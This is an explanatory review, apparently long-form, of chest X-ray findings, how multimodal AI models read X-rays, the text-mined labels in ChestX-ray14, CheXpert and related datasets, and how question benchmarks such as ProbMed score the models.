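# Medical knowledge and reliability of multimodal AI models answering questions about chest X-rays

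## Chest X-rays and the models that answer questions about them

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the chest, made by sending X-rays through the body onto a detector. Doctors order one for breathlessness, fever or injury, to look for tuberculosis, and to monitor patients in intensive care. It is among the most common imaging tests in medicine. A multimodal model is a language model, like those behind chatbots, that also takes images as input. Given a chest X-ray and a question such as "Is there a pneumothorax?", it answers in words. *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of spoken X-ray readings by 501 radiologists and trainees. Sharma, Long and colleagues counted ten open-source models of this kind for chest X-rays in early 2026, alongside more than 35 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared.

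Researchers have mostly studied how much medicine these models know, and how reliable their answers are, by scoring the models on public collections of X-rays such as ChestX-ray14. The scores support different conclusions, and understanding why requires some background on the X-rays, the models and how the scores are calculated.

### What the film shows

Air looks dark on a chest X-ray because X-rays pass through it, while bone, fluid and metal look white because they stop more of the rays. The image flattens the chest into one plane, so the heart's shadow can hide a lump behind the heart. Computed tomography (CT) avoids this problem by building up cross-sections, so many studies use a CT scan from the same day to check what the X-ray reader should have found.

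The direction of the beam also affects how large the heart looks. For a back-to-front film (posteroanterior, or PA), the patient stands with the chest against the detector and breathes in fully. The online radiology reference Radiopaedia gives this as the standard frontal view in its entry *Chest x ray*. Patients too ill to stand have a front-to-back film (anteroposterior, or AP) instead, sitting up in bed or lying flat, often with a mobile machine. The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so on an AP film it is farther from the detector and casts a bigger shadow. *Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* adds that the image is also distorted because the X-ray source is closer than the usual 180 to 200 cm and because very sick patients often cannot take or hold a deep breath. On a PA film, a normal heart takes up no more than half the width of the chest, according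 to *Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*. The same heart may well look too wide on an AP film.

An AP film is also a sign that the patient may be seriously ill, whatever the lungs look like, and computer programs can pick up on this. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, list signals from the way a film was taken among the shortcuts open to medical image classifiers, since they correlate with how common a disease is.

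A finding is an abnormality visible on the film. Eight findings recur in tests of multimodal models. Most of the descriptions below follow the *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging* (Bankier and colleagues, 2024), a standard vocabulary for chest radiologists. The last column gives kappa, a measure of agreement between readers on which 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The kappa values come from Sharma and colleagues, who compared independent readings of 22,712 films, each with at least two readers.

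| Finding | What it is | Typical appearance | Agreement between readers (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | Air in the pleural space, the thin gap between the lung and the chest wall | A fine curved line at the edge of the lung | 0.92 |
| Pleural effusion | Excess fluid in the pleural space | A blunted corner between ribs and diaphragm; if large, an even white area low in the chest | 0.90 |
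| Cardiomegaly | An enlarged heart | A heart wider than half the chest on a PA film | 0.89 |
| Misplaced tube | A breathing tube, feeding tube or catheter in the wrong position | A line that ends or runs where it should not | 0.78 (presence of a device only) |
| Edema | Fluid in the lung tissue | Can show as thin lines at right angles to the lung's outer edge | 0.71 |
| Atelectasis | Partial or complete collapse of lung | A smaller, whiter area, often with neighbouring structures out of place | 0.69 |
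| Consolidation | Fluid or other material where the air in the lung should be | An even white area | 0.61 |
| Pneumonia | Infection of the lung | White areas, sometimes with an effusion | 0.30 |

The bottom two rows, consolidation and pneumonia, are easy to confuse. Consolidation is a description, meaning that something unspecified has replaced the air. Pneumonia is a diagnosis of the cause, and the same white area might have a different one. Sharma and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement in their data to vague labels rather than rare findings. For example, fractures were rare in their films, yet readers agreed on them fairly well (0.70). So when a test marks a model's answer about pneumonia wrong, it might have marked a second radiologist's answer wrong too.

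Doctors need to know whether a tube is in the right place, but the kappa of 0.78 measures agreement only on whether readers mentioned a device at all. FPnotebook, a reference for family doctors, advises tracing feeding tubes and intravenous lines along their full length and checking that a breathing tube ends above the fork of the windpipe.

### How often radiologists disagree and miss things

High agreement among readers does not guarantee a correct reading. The readers in *CheXthought* agreed almost perfectly about pneumothorax, yet their readings mentioned only 55.4% of the cases in the original hospital reports. The data cannot show whether the new readers overlooked many of the rest, the first radiologist knew something that was not visible on the film, or the original report was wrong.

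Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured errors in routine chest X-ray reports in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*. The study covered 478 emergency patients in Seoul who had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Three chest radiologists graded the X-ray reports that their colleagues had written in ordinary practice, without knowing who or what had written each one. In 200 of their 1,434 ratings (13.9%), they found a clinically significant miss that they considered unacceptable. Including significant misses that they thought understandable raises the figure to 30.3%. The reports mentioned 43.1% of the pleural effusions and 60.7% of the lung opacities (white areas of any cause) found on CT.

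These numbers probably understate how well radiologists read chest X-rays. CT reveals abnormalities that no one could see on the X-ray. The reports had a median length of five words, so a radiologist may have seen a small effusion and left it out. Trainees wrote most of the reports before March 2024. After that, a strike by junior doctors left the qualified radiologists to cover the emergency department on top of their own work. The qualified radiologists' reports were graded "unacceptable" slightly more often than the trainees' (15.8% against 13.3%), which may reflect the strike. Still, many of the reference answers used to test multimodal models come from hospital reports written under pressure.

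### From film to answer

Multimodal models differ in their details, but many follow much the same route. Hashmi, Saeed and Lippert (2026), in *AnatomiX, an Anatomy-Aware Grounded Multimodal Large Language Model for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, and Nath, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VILA-M3*, describe it for two models of their own:

1. The software scales the film to a fixed size and cuts it into a grid of small squares, or patches. A film of 448 by 448 pixels, cut into squares 14 pixels wide, would give 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches.
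2. An image encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of $d$ numbers. A film with $P$ patches becomes a table of $P \times d$ numbers.
3. A connector converts every vector to the length that the language model uses for its own words. In *VILA-M3* this is a projection layer, for which Nath and colleagues favour a single matrix multiplication. They liken the result to feeding the language model a foreign language.
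4. The language model receives the converted patches and the words of the question as one sequence. It computes a probability $p(w \mid x_{<t})$ for every word or word fragment $w$ that could come next, given everything before it, $x_{<t}$. It outputs one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete.

The last step combines the patches and the question in one calculation, and nothing in the formula ensures that the patches have much effect on the answer. When the question is "Is there a pleural effusion?", a model may output "Yes" because the patches at the base of the lung are evenly white. It may also output "Yes" because effusions are common in hospital patients, or because questions that name a finding in its training data usually had "Yes" as the answer. The user can't tell from the answer which of these reasons produced it. As Lotfinia and colleagues point out,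 a model that relies on the finding named in the question can score as well as one that uses the film, and experiments that swap or remove the film have found models that do this.

Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably show how it reached that answer. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they computed their answers.

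A model can also use the image to answer a question and still understand it poorly. Hashmi and colleagues mirrored a film left to right and tested RadVLM, a model built for chest X-rays. RadVLM had marked disease on the correct side in ordinary films, but it failed to identify the anatomical structures in the mirrored one. They conclude that such models rely on where structures usually appear in the image. Their evidence is a few example images picked by the developers of a rival model, so it shows that the failure happens but gives little indication of how often.

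### Three meanings of "medical knowledge"

People who say that a model "has medical knowledge" may mean any of three abilities.

Recall is the ability to state facts. A model trained on enough medical text can explain, without seeing an X-ray, that a pneumothorax is hard to see when the patient lies flat. Recognition is the ability to tell from the pixels that a particular X-ray shows a pneumothorax, which a program can do without being able to generate text. The third ability, combination, is using facts and the image together to reach a conclusion that neither would support alone.

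Tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air builds up pressure in the chest, is an example of the third. The film typically shows the heart and windpipe pushed to the opposite side and the diaphragm pressed down. But Bankier and colleagues note that the definitive diagnosis depends on the patient's clinical and physiological state. A model asked about such a patient has to detect the shift, identify what it suggests and connect it with the falling blood pressure described in the question.

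Lotfinia and colleagues compared systems that illustrate this division. One, MedGemma-27B-text, receives only the question, so it must rely on recall. Another combines RAD-DINO, an image encoder, with a simple statistical classifier for each finding, so it can recognise findings but cannot process language. The multimodal models can draw on both recall and the image, but they do not necessarily use both.

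Combining a film with the patient's history is not easy for people either. Sharma and colleagues compared readers on 25,666 films, each read by at least one person who referred to the history and at least one who did not. Those who referred to it matched the original report only 1.38 percentage points more often on average. The history helped on 29.4% of the films and hurt on 26.7%.

### The main families of model

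General models include the most familiar ones, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, as well as models whose weights anyone can download, such as Gemma and Qwen3-VL. Medically tuned models, such as Google's MedGemma, Alibaba's Lingshu and LLaVA-Med, have had further training on medical images and text. Chest-only models, including CheXagent, RadVLM and Microsoft's MAIRA-2, specialise in chest X-rays.

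Some models in one family are built from models in another. MedGemma is a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, and AnatomiX, a chest-only model, uses MedGemma's language model.

The case for specialising is that general models lack the detailed expertise that medicine demands. Nath and colleagues argued in 2024 that GPT-4o and Gemini relied on memorised internet knowledge and missed fine visual detail. Their own model could call on outside help: for a chest X-ray it could trigger a separate set of image classifiers, get back a list of yes-or-no statements about 18 diseases, and then write its answer. (In a system like that, the answer has yet another possible source.)

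The models they criticised are now old, and newer comparisons are less one-sided. Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists grade written reasoning about 300 films from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what wrote it. GPT 5.2, a general model since superseded, averaged 4.14 and MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.13. MedGemma was clearly better at locating findings on the film (4.34 against 3.79). The human readings averaged 4.81.

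### Sensitivity, specificity and what a "yes" is worth

Four measures appear in nearly every study. Sensitivity is the share of films with the finding for which the model answers "yes". Specificity is the share of films without the finding for which it answers "no". Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. Predictive value is the share of the model's answers that are right, calculated separately for "yes" answers (positive predictive value) and "no" answers (negative predictive value).

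Suppose a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% is tested on 1,000 films, of which 20 (2%) show a pneumothorax. It detects 18 of the 20 and misses 2. Of the other 980 films, it correctly classifies 882 as negative and wrongly flags 98 as positive. Of its 116 positive results, 18 are correct, a positive predictive value of 15.5%. Of its 884 negative results, 882 are correct, a negative predictive value of 99.8%.

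Plain accuracy does not show all this. The model is right on 900 of the 1,000 films, or 90%, but a model that always answered "no" would be right on 980, or 98%. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, would be only 50% for the model that always answered "no", because its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%.

A pneumothorax prevalence of 2% is realistic. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study of 940 patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, 2.2% had a pneumothorax and 21.0% a pleural effusion. A high negative predictive value is easy to achieve when a finding is as rare as pneumothorax. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department sample in which 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax. The AI system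 missed one of the four, yet its negative predictive value was 99.7%.

Tests often use a very different mix. One block of Lotfinia and colleagues' questions has 50 films with and 50 films without each of 13 findings. With an even mix, a "yes" from the model in the example would be right 90% of the time. It would be right 69% of the time at 20% prevalence, roughly that of effusion in the study of 940 patients, and less than one time in six for pneumothorax at 2%.

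## The labels in ChestX-ray14 and later datasets

A test needs reference answers to mark responses against. Radiologists' time is expensive, so test-makers often take these answers from collections of X-ray films that hospitals have already published with labels. ChestX-ray14, released in 2017 by the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), is one of the oldest large collections. It had more than ten times as many films as the largest public collection before it. The dataset catalogue of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) still includes it (Summers, 2026, *ChestX-ray8 (also referred to as ChestX-ray14)*), and ProbMed, a set of yes-or-no questions described in the next section, uses its films.

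Almost all of ChestX-ray14's labels are text-mined, meaning that software assigned findings to each film from the radiologist's written report, without using the image.

### From report to label

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, drew on the Clinical Center's archive of films and reports from 1992 to 2015. They first released 108,948 frontal films with eight labels, and later expanded the collection to 112,120 films of 30,805 patients with fourteen labels: atelectasis, cardiomegaly, consolidation, edema, effusion, emphysema, fibrosis, hernia, infiltration, mass, nodule, pleural thickening, pneumonia and pneumothorax. A film can have several of these labels, and the 60,412 films for which the software found none of the fourteen are labeled "no finding".

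Some labels are far more common than others. In *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification*, Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues (2019) counted infiltration, a loose term for a white area in the lung, on 17.7% of the films. Pneumothorax is on 4.7%, pneumonia on 1.3% and hernia on 0.2%. Two in five films are AP films, which hospitals take of patients too ill to stand.

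The software turned a report into labels in five steps:

1. It took the sections headed "Findings" and "Impression", or the whole report if it had neither.
2. Two existing programs, DNorm and MetaMap, marked every phrase that named a disease and matched synonyms to a single concept. Wang and colleagues pooled the results of both so as to miss as little as possible.
3. A parser worked out the grammar of each sentence, that is, which words depend on which.
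4. Hand-written rules deleted the mentions that the radiologist had denied ("no evidence of") or hedged ("may represent").
5. The mentions that were left became the film's labels.

The grammar matters because radiologists deny findings in long lists. Wang and colleagues give the example "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion". A simple search for "clear of" followed by a disease would recognize only the first item as negated and wrongly label the film with pneumothorax and effusion. Their rule follows the grammatical link from "clear" to all three. But their method also deletes hedged mentions, so a film on which the radiologist suspected pneumonia is labeled no differently from one on which the radiologist ruled it out.

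The rules can also miss a simple negation. In one report that Wang and colleagues print, the radiologist described a 2.2 cm nodule low in the left lung and wrote that the lungs were "clear without infiltrate or effusion". Step 2 correctly marks "nodule", "infiltrate" and "effusion". Step 3 should connect the last two to "without", and step 4 includes a rule for that pattern. The rules removed effusion but not infiltrate, so the film's labels are nodule and infiltration. Wang and colleagues don't comment on the error. The parser may have analysed the sentence incorrectly, since "no infiltrate or effusion" in another of their printed reports produced neither label. A model that correctly answered "no" to "Is there infiltration?" on the nodule film would be marked wrong.

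Wang and colleagues print eight reports with their labels, and two more of these appear to be mislabeled. One report includes the phrase "Infiltrates and effusions decreasing" but has an infiltration label and no effusion label. Another has a pneumonia label, although the word "pneumonia" does not appear in the printed report. All eight come from the first version of the dataset, and Wang and colleagues updated the labels when they added the other six findings.

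To check the final labels, two annotators marked the fourteen findings in 900 reports by hand. The software's labels had a positive predictive value and a sensitivity of 94.4%. On a second set of reports, from Indiana, the figures were 89.8% and 85.0%. These are good results for a program that reads text, but the annotators also worked from the reports, so the check doesn't measure whether the labels match the films.

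Less than 1% of the films in the collection have annotations that someone made while looking at the image. A radiologist drew 1,600 boxes on 983 films, 200 for each of the original eight findings. The radiologist started with the film and the name of a finding and marked where it was, so the boxes are not an independent check on whether the finding was there.

### What a radiologist found in the films

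In Oakden-Rayner's *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist looked at the films themselves, about 700 from ChestX-ray14 (50 for each label) and a similar number from MURA, a collection of arm and shoulder X-rays. For most ChestX-ray14 labels, the positive predictive value was 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the value in the dataset's documentation. Most of the documented values were above 90%, so roughly 15% to 35% of the films with a typical label did not visibly show the finding.

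That range is imprecise because, with only fifty films, a value of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. One radiologist's reading can also be wrong, especially for findings such as pneumonia, on which readers often disagree, and the doctor who wrote the original report may have known the patient's history or had earlier films to compare. So the gap reflects both the software's errors and ordinary disagreement between doctors, and both affect any test that scores a model against the labels.

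Oakden-Rayner also found that some labels overlap in meaning. Infiltration, consolidation and pneumonia can all refer to the same white area, and the label a film gets depends partly on which word the radiologist used. One report printed by Wang and colleagues describes a single area at the base of the left lung as "infiltrate/atelectasis", and the film carries both labels. If the radiologist had written only "infiltrate", a model that answered "yes" to atelectasis would be marked wrong. The word "emphysema" has the opposite problem, since it can mean either a lung disease or air trapped under the skin (subcutaneous emphysema).

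Correct labels can still make a misleading test. Doctors treat many pneumothoraces with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and the drain is much easier to see on a film than the thin line at the edge of the lung. According to Oakden-Rayner, 80% of the pneumothorax films showed a drain. A program that detected only drains would therefore have a sensitivity of about 80% on these films. It would miss every patient without a drain, and those are the patients for whom a warning would be useful, because doctors already know about the others. The overall score would not reveal this, so someone has to mark which films have drains and score the two groups separately.

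### Why wrong labels do more harm in a test than in training

In their description of ChestX-ray14, copied on Coscine's *NIH Chest X-Ray Dataset* page, Wang and colleagues estimated that the labels were more than 90% accurate and called them "suitable for weakly-supervised learning", which means training on plentiful but imprecise labels. They argued that there was little alternative, because people without medical training can label photographs of cats but not X-rays, and having radiologists mark every finding on 100,000 films might be unworkable.

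There is a good mathematical reason why such labels can be enough for training. Take all the films with a certain appearance, and let $p$ be the share that really show an effusion. If a fraction $e$ of labels is wrong at random, the share of these films with an effusion label is

$$q = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = e + (1-2e)p.$$

As long as $e$ is below one half, $q$ increases with $p$. Random errors average out over enough films, so a network that learns $q$ from them will rank films by likelihood of effusion in the same order as a network that learned $p$ from perfect labels.

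Baltruschat and colleagues' results fit this argument. They measured their networks by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random film with a given label higher than a random film without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Their best network averaged 0.82 across the fourteen labels, while a simple program that received only the patient's age, sex and type of film (PA or AP) averaged 0.61. The networks had clearly learned something from the images, but it is harder to say how much of that was medical knowledge, because the 0.82 was measured against text-mined labels.

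In a test, the errors do not average out. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $a$, and again a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong at random. The model scores a mark when it and the label are both right, or when both are wrong, so with yes-or-no answers its expected score is

$$S = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

At $e = 0.1$, a perfect reader ($a = 1$) scores 90%. A reader who is right 90% of the time scores 82%, so a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8. Adding films makes these scores more precise but no closer to the reader's true accuracy. A tester who knew $e$ could calculate that accuracy from the score, using $a = (S-e)/(1-2e)$, but only if the errors are random.

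Many of the label errors in ChestX-ray14 follow the phrasing of reports, the presence of chest drains and the habits of one hospital, and a model can learn such patterns. If 100 films in a test of 1,000 have the wrong label, a perfect reader scores 900. A model that answers correctly on 870 of the 900 correctly labelled films and repeats the label's mistake on 60 of the other 100 scores 870 + 60 = 930. It outscores the perfect reader even though it is right on only 870 + 40 = 910 films and wrong on 90.

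In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained a network to tell which of four public datasets a film came from, using only the pixels. It was almost always right. A model trained on several datasets could therefore, in principle, learn a different set of labelling habits for each. A later section describes how naming the dataset in the question can raise a multimodal model's score, which would fit the idea that models learn these habits.

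Label errors are also unlikely to be split evenly between "yes" and "no". When a finding is rare, nearly all the "no" labels are right, and the errors are concentrated in the "yes" labels. Suppose a test uses 50 films labeled "yes" and 50 labeled "no", and 30% of the "yes" films do not show the finding, while all the "no" labels are correct. A perfect reader would say "yes" to 35 films and "no" to 65, and score 85%. Its apparent sensitivity would be 70%, so it would seem to miss three cases in ten.

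### Relabelling by panels of radiologists

The direct remedy is to have radiologists relabel the test films. Steiner and Shetty (2019), in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*, describe how Google did this for part of ChestX-ray14. They warned that label errors can be "especially problematic during model evaluation", so three radiologists reviewed every film used for final tuning and testing and settled their disagreements by discussion. For training, a language-processing program labelled more than 560,000 films from the Apollo hospitals in India, and radiologists reviewed about 37,000 films across the two collections.

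The discussion took place online and anonymously, so that a senior or forceful colleague would not dominate it. It often preserved difficult findings that only one of the three had noticed at first, and that a simple majority vote would have discarded.

Google released the panel's labels for 4,374 ChestX-ray14 films, 1,962 of them for testing. The labels cover four findings: pneumothorax, nodule or mass, fracture, and airspace opacity. Airspace opacity is a broad term for white areas where there should be air, so the panel didn't have to choose between infiltration, consolidation and pneumonia. Researchers who fill in a form can get the expert labels from this study and a second one through Google Cloud. The relabelled films make up about 4% of the collection, so a test on ChestX-ray14 probably uses the text-mined labels if its description doesn't mention expert ones.

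Better reference answers also showed how hard the films were. Individual radiologists detected about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in the Indian films. Steiner and Shetty attribute the gap to more difficult cases in the Indian collection. The drains in ChestX-ray14 may also contribute, though Steiner and Shetty don't discuss the drains. Whatever the cause, a model's sensitivity on ChestX-ray14 is a poor guide to its sensitivity elsewhere.

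### CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, PadChest and VinDr-CXR

Several larger collections followed. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a collection of films from Stanford. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) introduced a labelled version of MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital. PadChest comes from Spain, and Rafferty and colleagues describe how its makers labelled it. VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam, is much smaller, and its labels don't come from text mining.

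| Dataset | Source | Films | Where the labels come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Maryland, 1992–2015 | 112,120 | Text mining; reports not public |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital, California, 2002–2017 | 224,316 | Text mining, with an "uncertain" label; radiologists for 700 validation and test studies |
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | Two text-mining tools |
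| PadChest | Hospital San Juan, Spain, 2009–2017 | 160,868 | Manual review of 27% of the reports; a neural network for the rest |
| VinDr-CXR | Two hospitals in Hanoi | 18,000 | Radiologists looking at the films |

The main change in CheXpert was how it handled doubt. Irvin and colleagues wrote new rules that classify each mention of a finding as positive, negative or uncertain, and the order of the rules matters. The word "exclude" normally signals a denial, so a program that checks for denials first will label a film negative if its report says "cannot exclude pneumothorax". Their program first checks for certain expressions of doubt, including "cannot exclude", so it labels the film uncertain.

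Irvin and colleagues compared their rules with the NIH method on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had annotated. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the relevant mentions and raises few false alarms. The two methods were nearly equal on denials of pneumothorax (0.971 for the NIH method and 0.977 for the new rules). The NIH method scored much lower on uncertain mentions of pneumothorax (0.167 against 0.762) and on denials of cardiomegaly (0.000 against 0.909). The new rules had an advantage because they were developed on reports from the same hospital, but that is unlikely to explain a score of zero for the NIH method.

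CheXpert keeps an "uncertain" label, so test-makers must decide how to treat it. In its training set, 2.4% of studies are positive for pneumonia and 8.3% are uncertain. If test-makers count "uncertain" as "yes", more than three-quarters of the pneumonia cases will be ones the radiologist was unsure about. Counting it as "no" puts suspected pneumonias among the healthy comparisons. Leaving these films out makes the test easier than clinical practice. Two tests that use CheXpert can therefore have different reference answers for the same film.

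Models "tested on CheXpert" may also have been scored against labels of different quality. The collection has a training set with text-mined labels, 200 validation studies labelled by three radiologists, and 500 test studies labelled by a consensus of five. A score on the 500 test studies is better evidence than a score on a sample of the rest.

Rafferty and colleagues checked the text-mined labels in these newer collections by having two radiologists each look at 120 films from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, with equal numbers from six categories. The radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with about half of the CheXpert labels. For pneumothorax, they agreed with between 20% and 40% of the labels.

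The low agreement is partly due to the study's design. One of the categories was "lung cancer", which is not a label in either dataset. On a consultant radiologist's advice, Rafferty and colleagues used the label "lung lesion" instead, though a lesion is not necessarily cancer. Without this category, agreement rises to between 52% and 65%, which is still low. The two radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the films, mostly because one accepted a finding that the other could not see.

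Both collections include the written reports, which help to separate these causes. For 70 of the CheXpert films, at least one radiologist had rejected the label, and in 64 of those cases the original report supported the radiologist. The pattern in MIMIC-CXR was similar. So the hospital's doctor had usually read the film correctly, and the software had taken the wrong label from the report. In one MIMIC-CXR example, a patient with a fever came "to evaluate for pneumonia" and the radiologist concluded "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia", but the software labeled the film as pneumonia.

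Outside researchers cannot repeat this check on ChestX-ray14 because its reports are not public. They also cannot learn from any report which findings the radiologist left out. As the previous section noted, reports from an emergency department in Seoul mentioned fewer than half of the effusions that CT showed. Text mining treats unmentioned findings as absent.

### REVEAL-CXR

For REVEAL-CXR, a newer test set, language models drafted the labels and radiologists approved them. Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) describe it in *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*. It has only 200 studies and twelve labels, and three chest radiologists checked each study.

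Wei and colleagues began with 13,735 studies that had never been public. This matters because a model's training data may have included the films and labels of ChestX-ray14. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, extracted the abnormal findings from each report, and a smaller model, Phi-4-Reasoning, matched them to the twelve labels. The team then selected 1,000 studies, each with at least one suggested label, for review by 17 radiologists from ten institutions in four countries. For each study, the radiologists saw the film and the suggested labels but not the report, and chose "agree all", "agree mostly" or "disagree".

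In 619 of the 1,000 studies, at least two of the three radiologists did not fully agree with the labels. One missing or doubtful finding was enough to prevent full agreement, and the problem may have been in the original report, so the language models did not necessarily misread 62% of the reports. Still, a test that used the models' labels unchecked would have had reference answers that most specialists would want to amend.

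Wei and colleagues chose the final 200 studies from the remaining 381. They kept all 123 with a less common finding, such as a pneumothorax or a lung mass, and added the 77 others with the most findings. They published 100 of the 200 and held back the rest. Only the RSNA can test models on the unpublished studies, so developers cannot train on them.

These reference answers are probably more reliable than text-mined ones, but the radiologists judged labels that were already on the screen, and people are more likely to accept a machine's suggestion than to come up with it themselves. Wei and colleagues argue that difficult cases are the most useful for exposing a model's limits, but they kept only the studies on which at least two radiologists fully agreed, which removes many of the films that doctors find hard.

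The mix of patients is also unusual, since most were inpatients and most of the films are AP. Every study has at least one of the findings, so the set cannot be used to measure how often a model reports disease on a normal film. With only 100 studies, a model that gets 90 entirely right could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from about 84% to 96%.

Even with a short list of labels and no text mining at the final step, specialists still disagreed about when to use "airspace opacity", a broad category made by merging overlapping labels. Agreement between a radiologist and the majority had a kappa above 0.7 for most of the twelve findings, but 0.48 for airspace opacity. Kappa tends to fall when a finding is very common, and airspace opacity was present in 85% of the 1,000 studies, but a second measure that is less sensitive to prevalence was also low, at 0.50.

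## Question sets built from the labels

To test a multimodal model with a label such as "pneumonia", someone has to turn the label into a question, choose false statements to go with the true ones, and decide how to score the answers. These decisions can change the model's score by tens of percentage points, even when the X-rays and the model stay the same.

### How a box becomes a question

*Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 medical images. Of the images, 1,760 are ChestX-ray14 films. The other 4,543 are figures from open-access biomedical papers and include CT and MRI scans as well as X-rays. Chest X-rays from both sources account for 3,178 of the images and 27,530 of the questions, about half of each.

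Half of the ChestX-ray14 films are labeled healthy. The other half come from the small group with boxes drawn by a radiologist. In their preprint, Yan, He and colleagues (2024) count 880 films with boxes, fewer than the 983 that Wang and colleagues described.

One of the examples in the paper is a film with three labels: atelectasis, infiltration and pneumonia. Its questions come about as follows:

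1. The film has a single box, for pneumonia. The box starts 601 pixels from the left edge and 595 from the top, and it is 215 pixels wide and 180 high, so its centre is at about (708, 685).
2. The public films measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, so the centre is in the lower right of the picture. A frontal film shows the patient's left side on the right, and the software records the position as "lower left".
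3. Atelectasis and infiltration have no box. The software records them as present but without a position.
4. Templates turn this record into questions, and the software pairs each true statement with a false one.

Under the paper's rules, this film gets 13 questions. Two are about the type of image (one true, one false), two about the part of the body, one about whether anything is abnormal, six about the three findings, and two about where the pneumonia is. A healthy film gets only six questions. It has no true finding to ask about, so it gets one question about a false finding and none about position.

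Some reference answers are text-mined labels that no one checked against the image, even for X-rays that have a bounding box. For the figures from papers, GPT-4 extracted the findings and their positions from the captions.

Some of the statements meant to be false may be true, because the software picks a different body part, finding or position at random, and Yan and colleagues do not describe a step that removes overlapping terms. For example, if it picked "consolidation" as the false alternative to "infiltration", both terms could correctly describe the same white area. If it picked "left lung" as the false position for a pneumonia at the lower left, a correct "yes" would be marked wrong.

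Two medically trained reviewers checked 1,090 of the questions and accepted 97.79% of them. Dropping the rejected questions only changed GPT-4o's score from 55.63% to 55.59%. But it is unclear whether the reviewers looked at the images or only compared the questions with the labels and captions. If they did look at the images, a 2% rejection rate would be surprisingly low, given how many ChestX-ray14 labels Oakden-Rayner could not confirm from the images.

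### Paired scoring

Under paired scoring, a model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the true statement and "no" to the false statement paired with it. Suppose a model answers "yes" to true statements with probability $s$ and "no" to false ones with probability $t$. On single questions it scores $(s+t)/2$, its balanced accuracy. If its answers to a pair are independent, it gets both right with probability $st$.

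| Way of answering | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| Independent coin flips | 50% | 25% |
| Right 90% of the time on both kinds | 90% | 81% |

A model that answers "yes" with a fixed probability $y$, regardless of the film, gets $y(1-y)$ of the pairs right on average. This is highest at $y = 1/2$, where it equals 25%, so a bias toward "yes" or "no" doesn't raise the score.

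On chest X-rays, LLaVA-v1, a general open model from 2023, scored 50.05% on single questions about position but 0.11% on pairs, as a model would if it gave the same answer to everything. Its score of 0.12% on findings shows that this answer was "yes", because a model that always said "no" would have been right about every healthy film.

GPT-4o's score over the whole of ProbMed fell from 76.31% on single questions to 55.60% under pairing. The average drop for the twelve models was 27.78 points. Yan and colleagues call such drops alarming, but most of GPT-4o's is arithmetic. A model that was right on 76.31% of single questions, with its errors scattered at random, would get about $0.7631^2 = 58\%$ of pairs right. (This is a rough guide, because the questions differ in difficulty and those about abnormality have no partner.)

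On chest X-rays, GPT-4o answered 81.39% of the single questions about the body part correctly and got both questions right in 62.98% of the pairs. The share of pairs with both answers right, minus the share with both wrong, must equal $2 \times 0.8139 - 1 = 62.78\%$. So GPT-4o got both wrong on only about 0.2% of the films and exactly one right on about 37%. It would get exactly one right by agreeing that a film showed both a chest and a brain, or by denying both. Some of these errors may be refusals, since the scoring code in eric-ai-lab's *ProbMed* repository treats a reply without a "yes" or "no" as wrong.

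### What guessing would earn

These results are now dated. The project's official leaderboard, on UCSB-AI's *ProbMed* page, listed no model newer than GPT-4o in May 2026. But the paper's title makes a strong claim that depends on a number worth checking.

GPT-4o recognised the type of image on 97.03% of pairs, which raised its overall score. On findings, it scored 29.30%, and GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 35.19%. Both scores are below the 35.67% that Yan and colleagues give for random answers.

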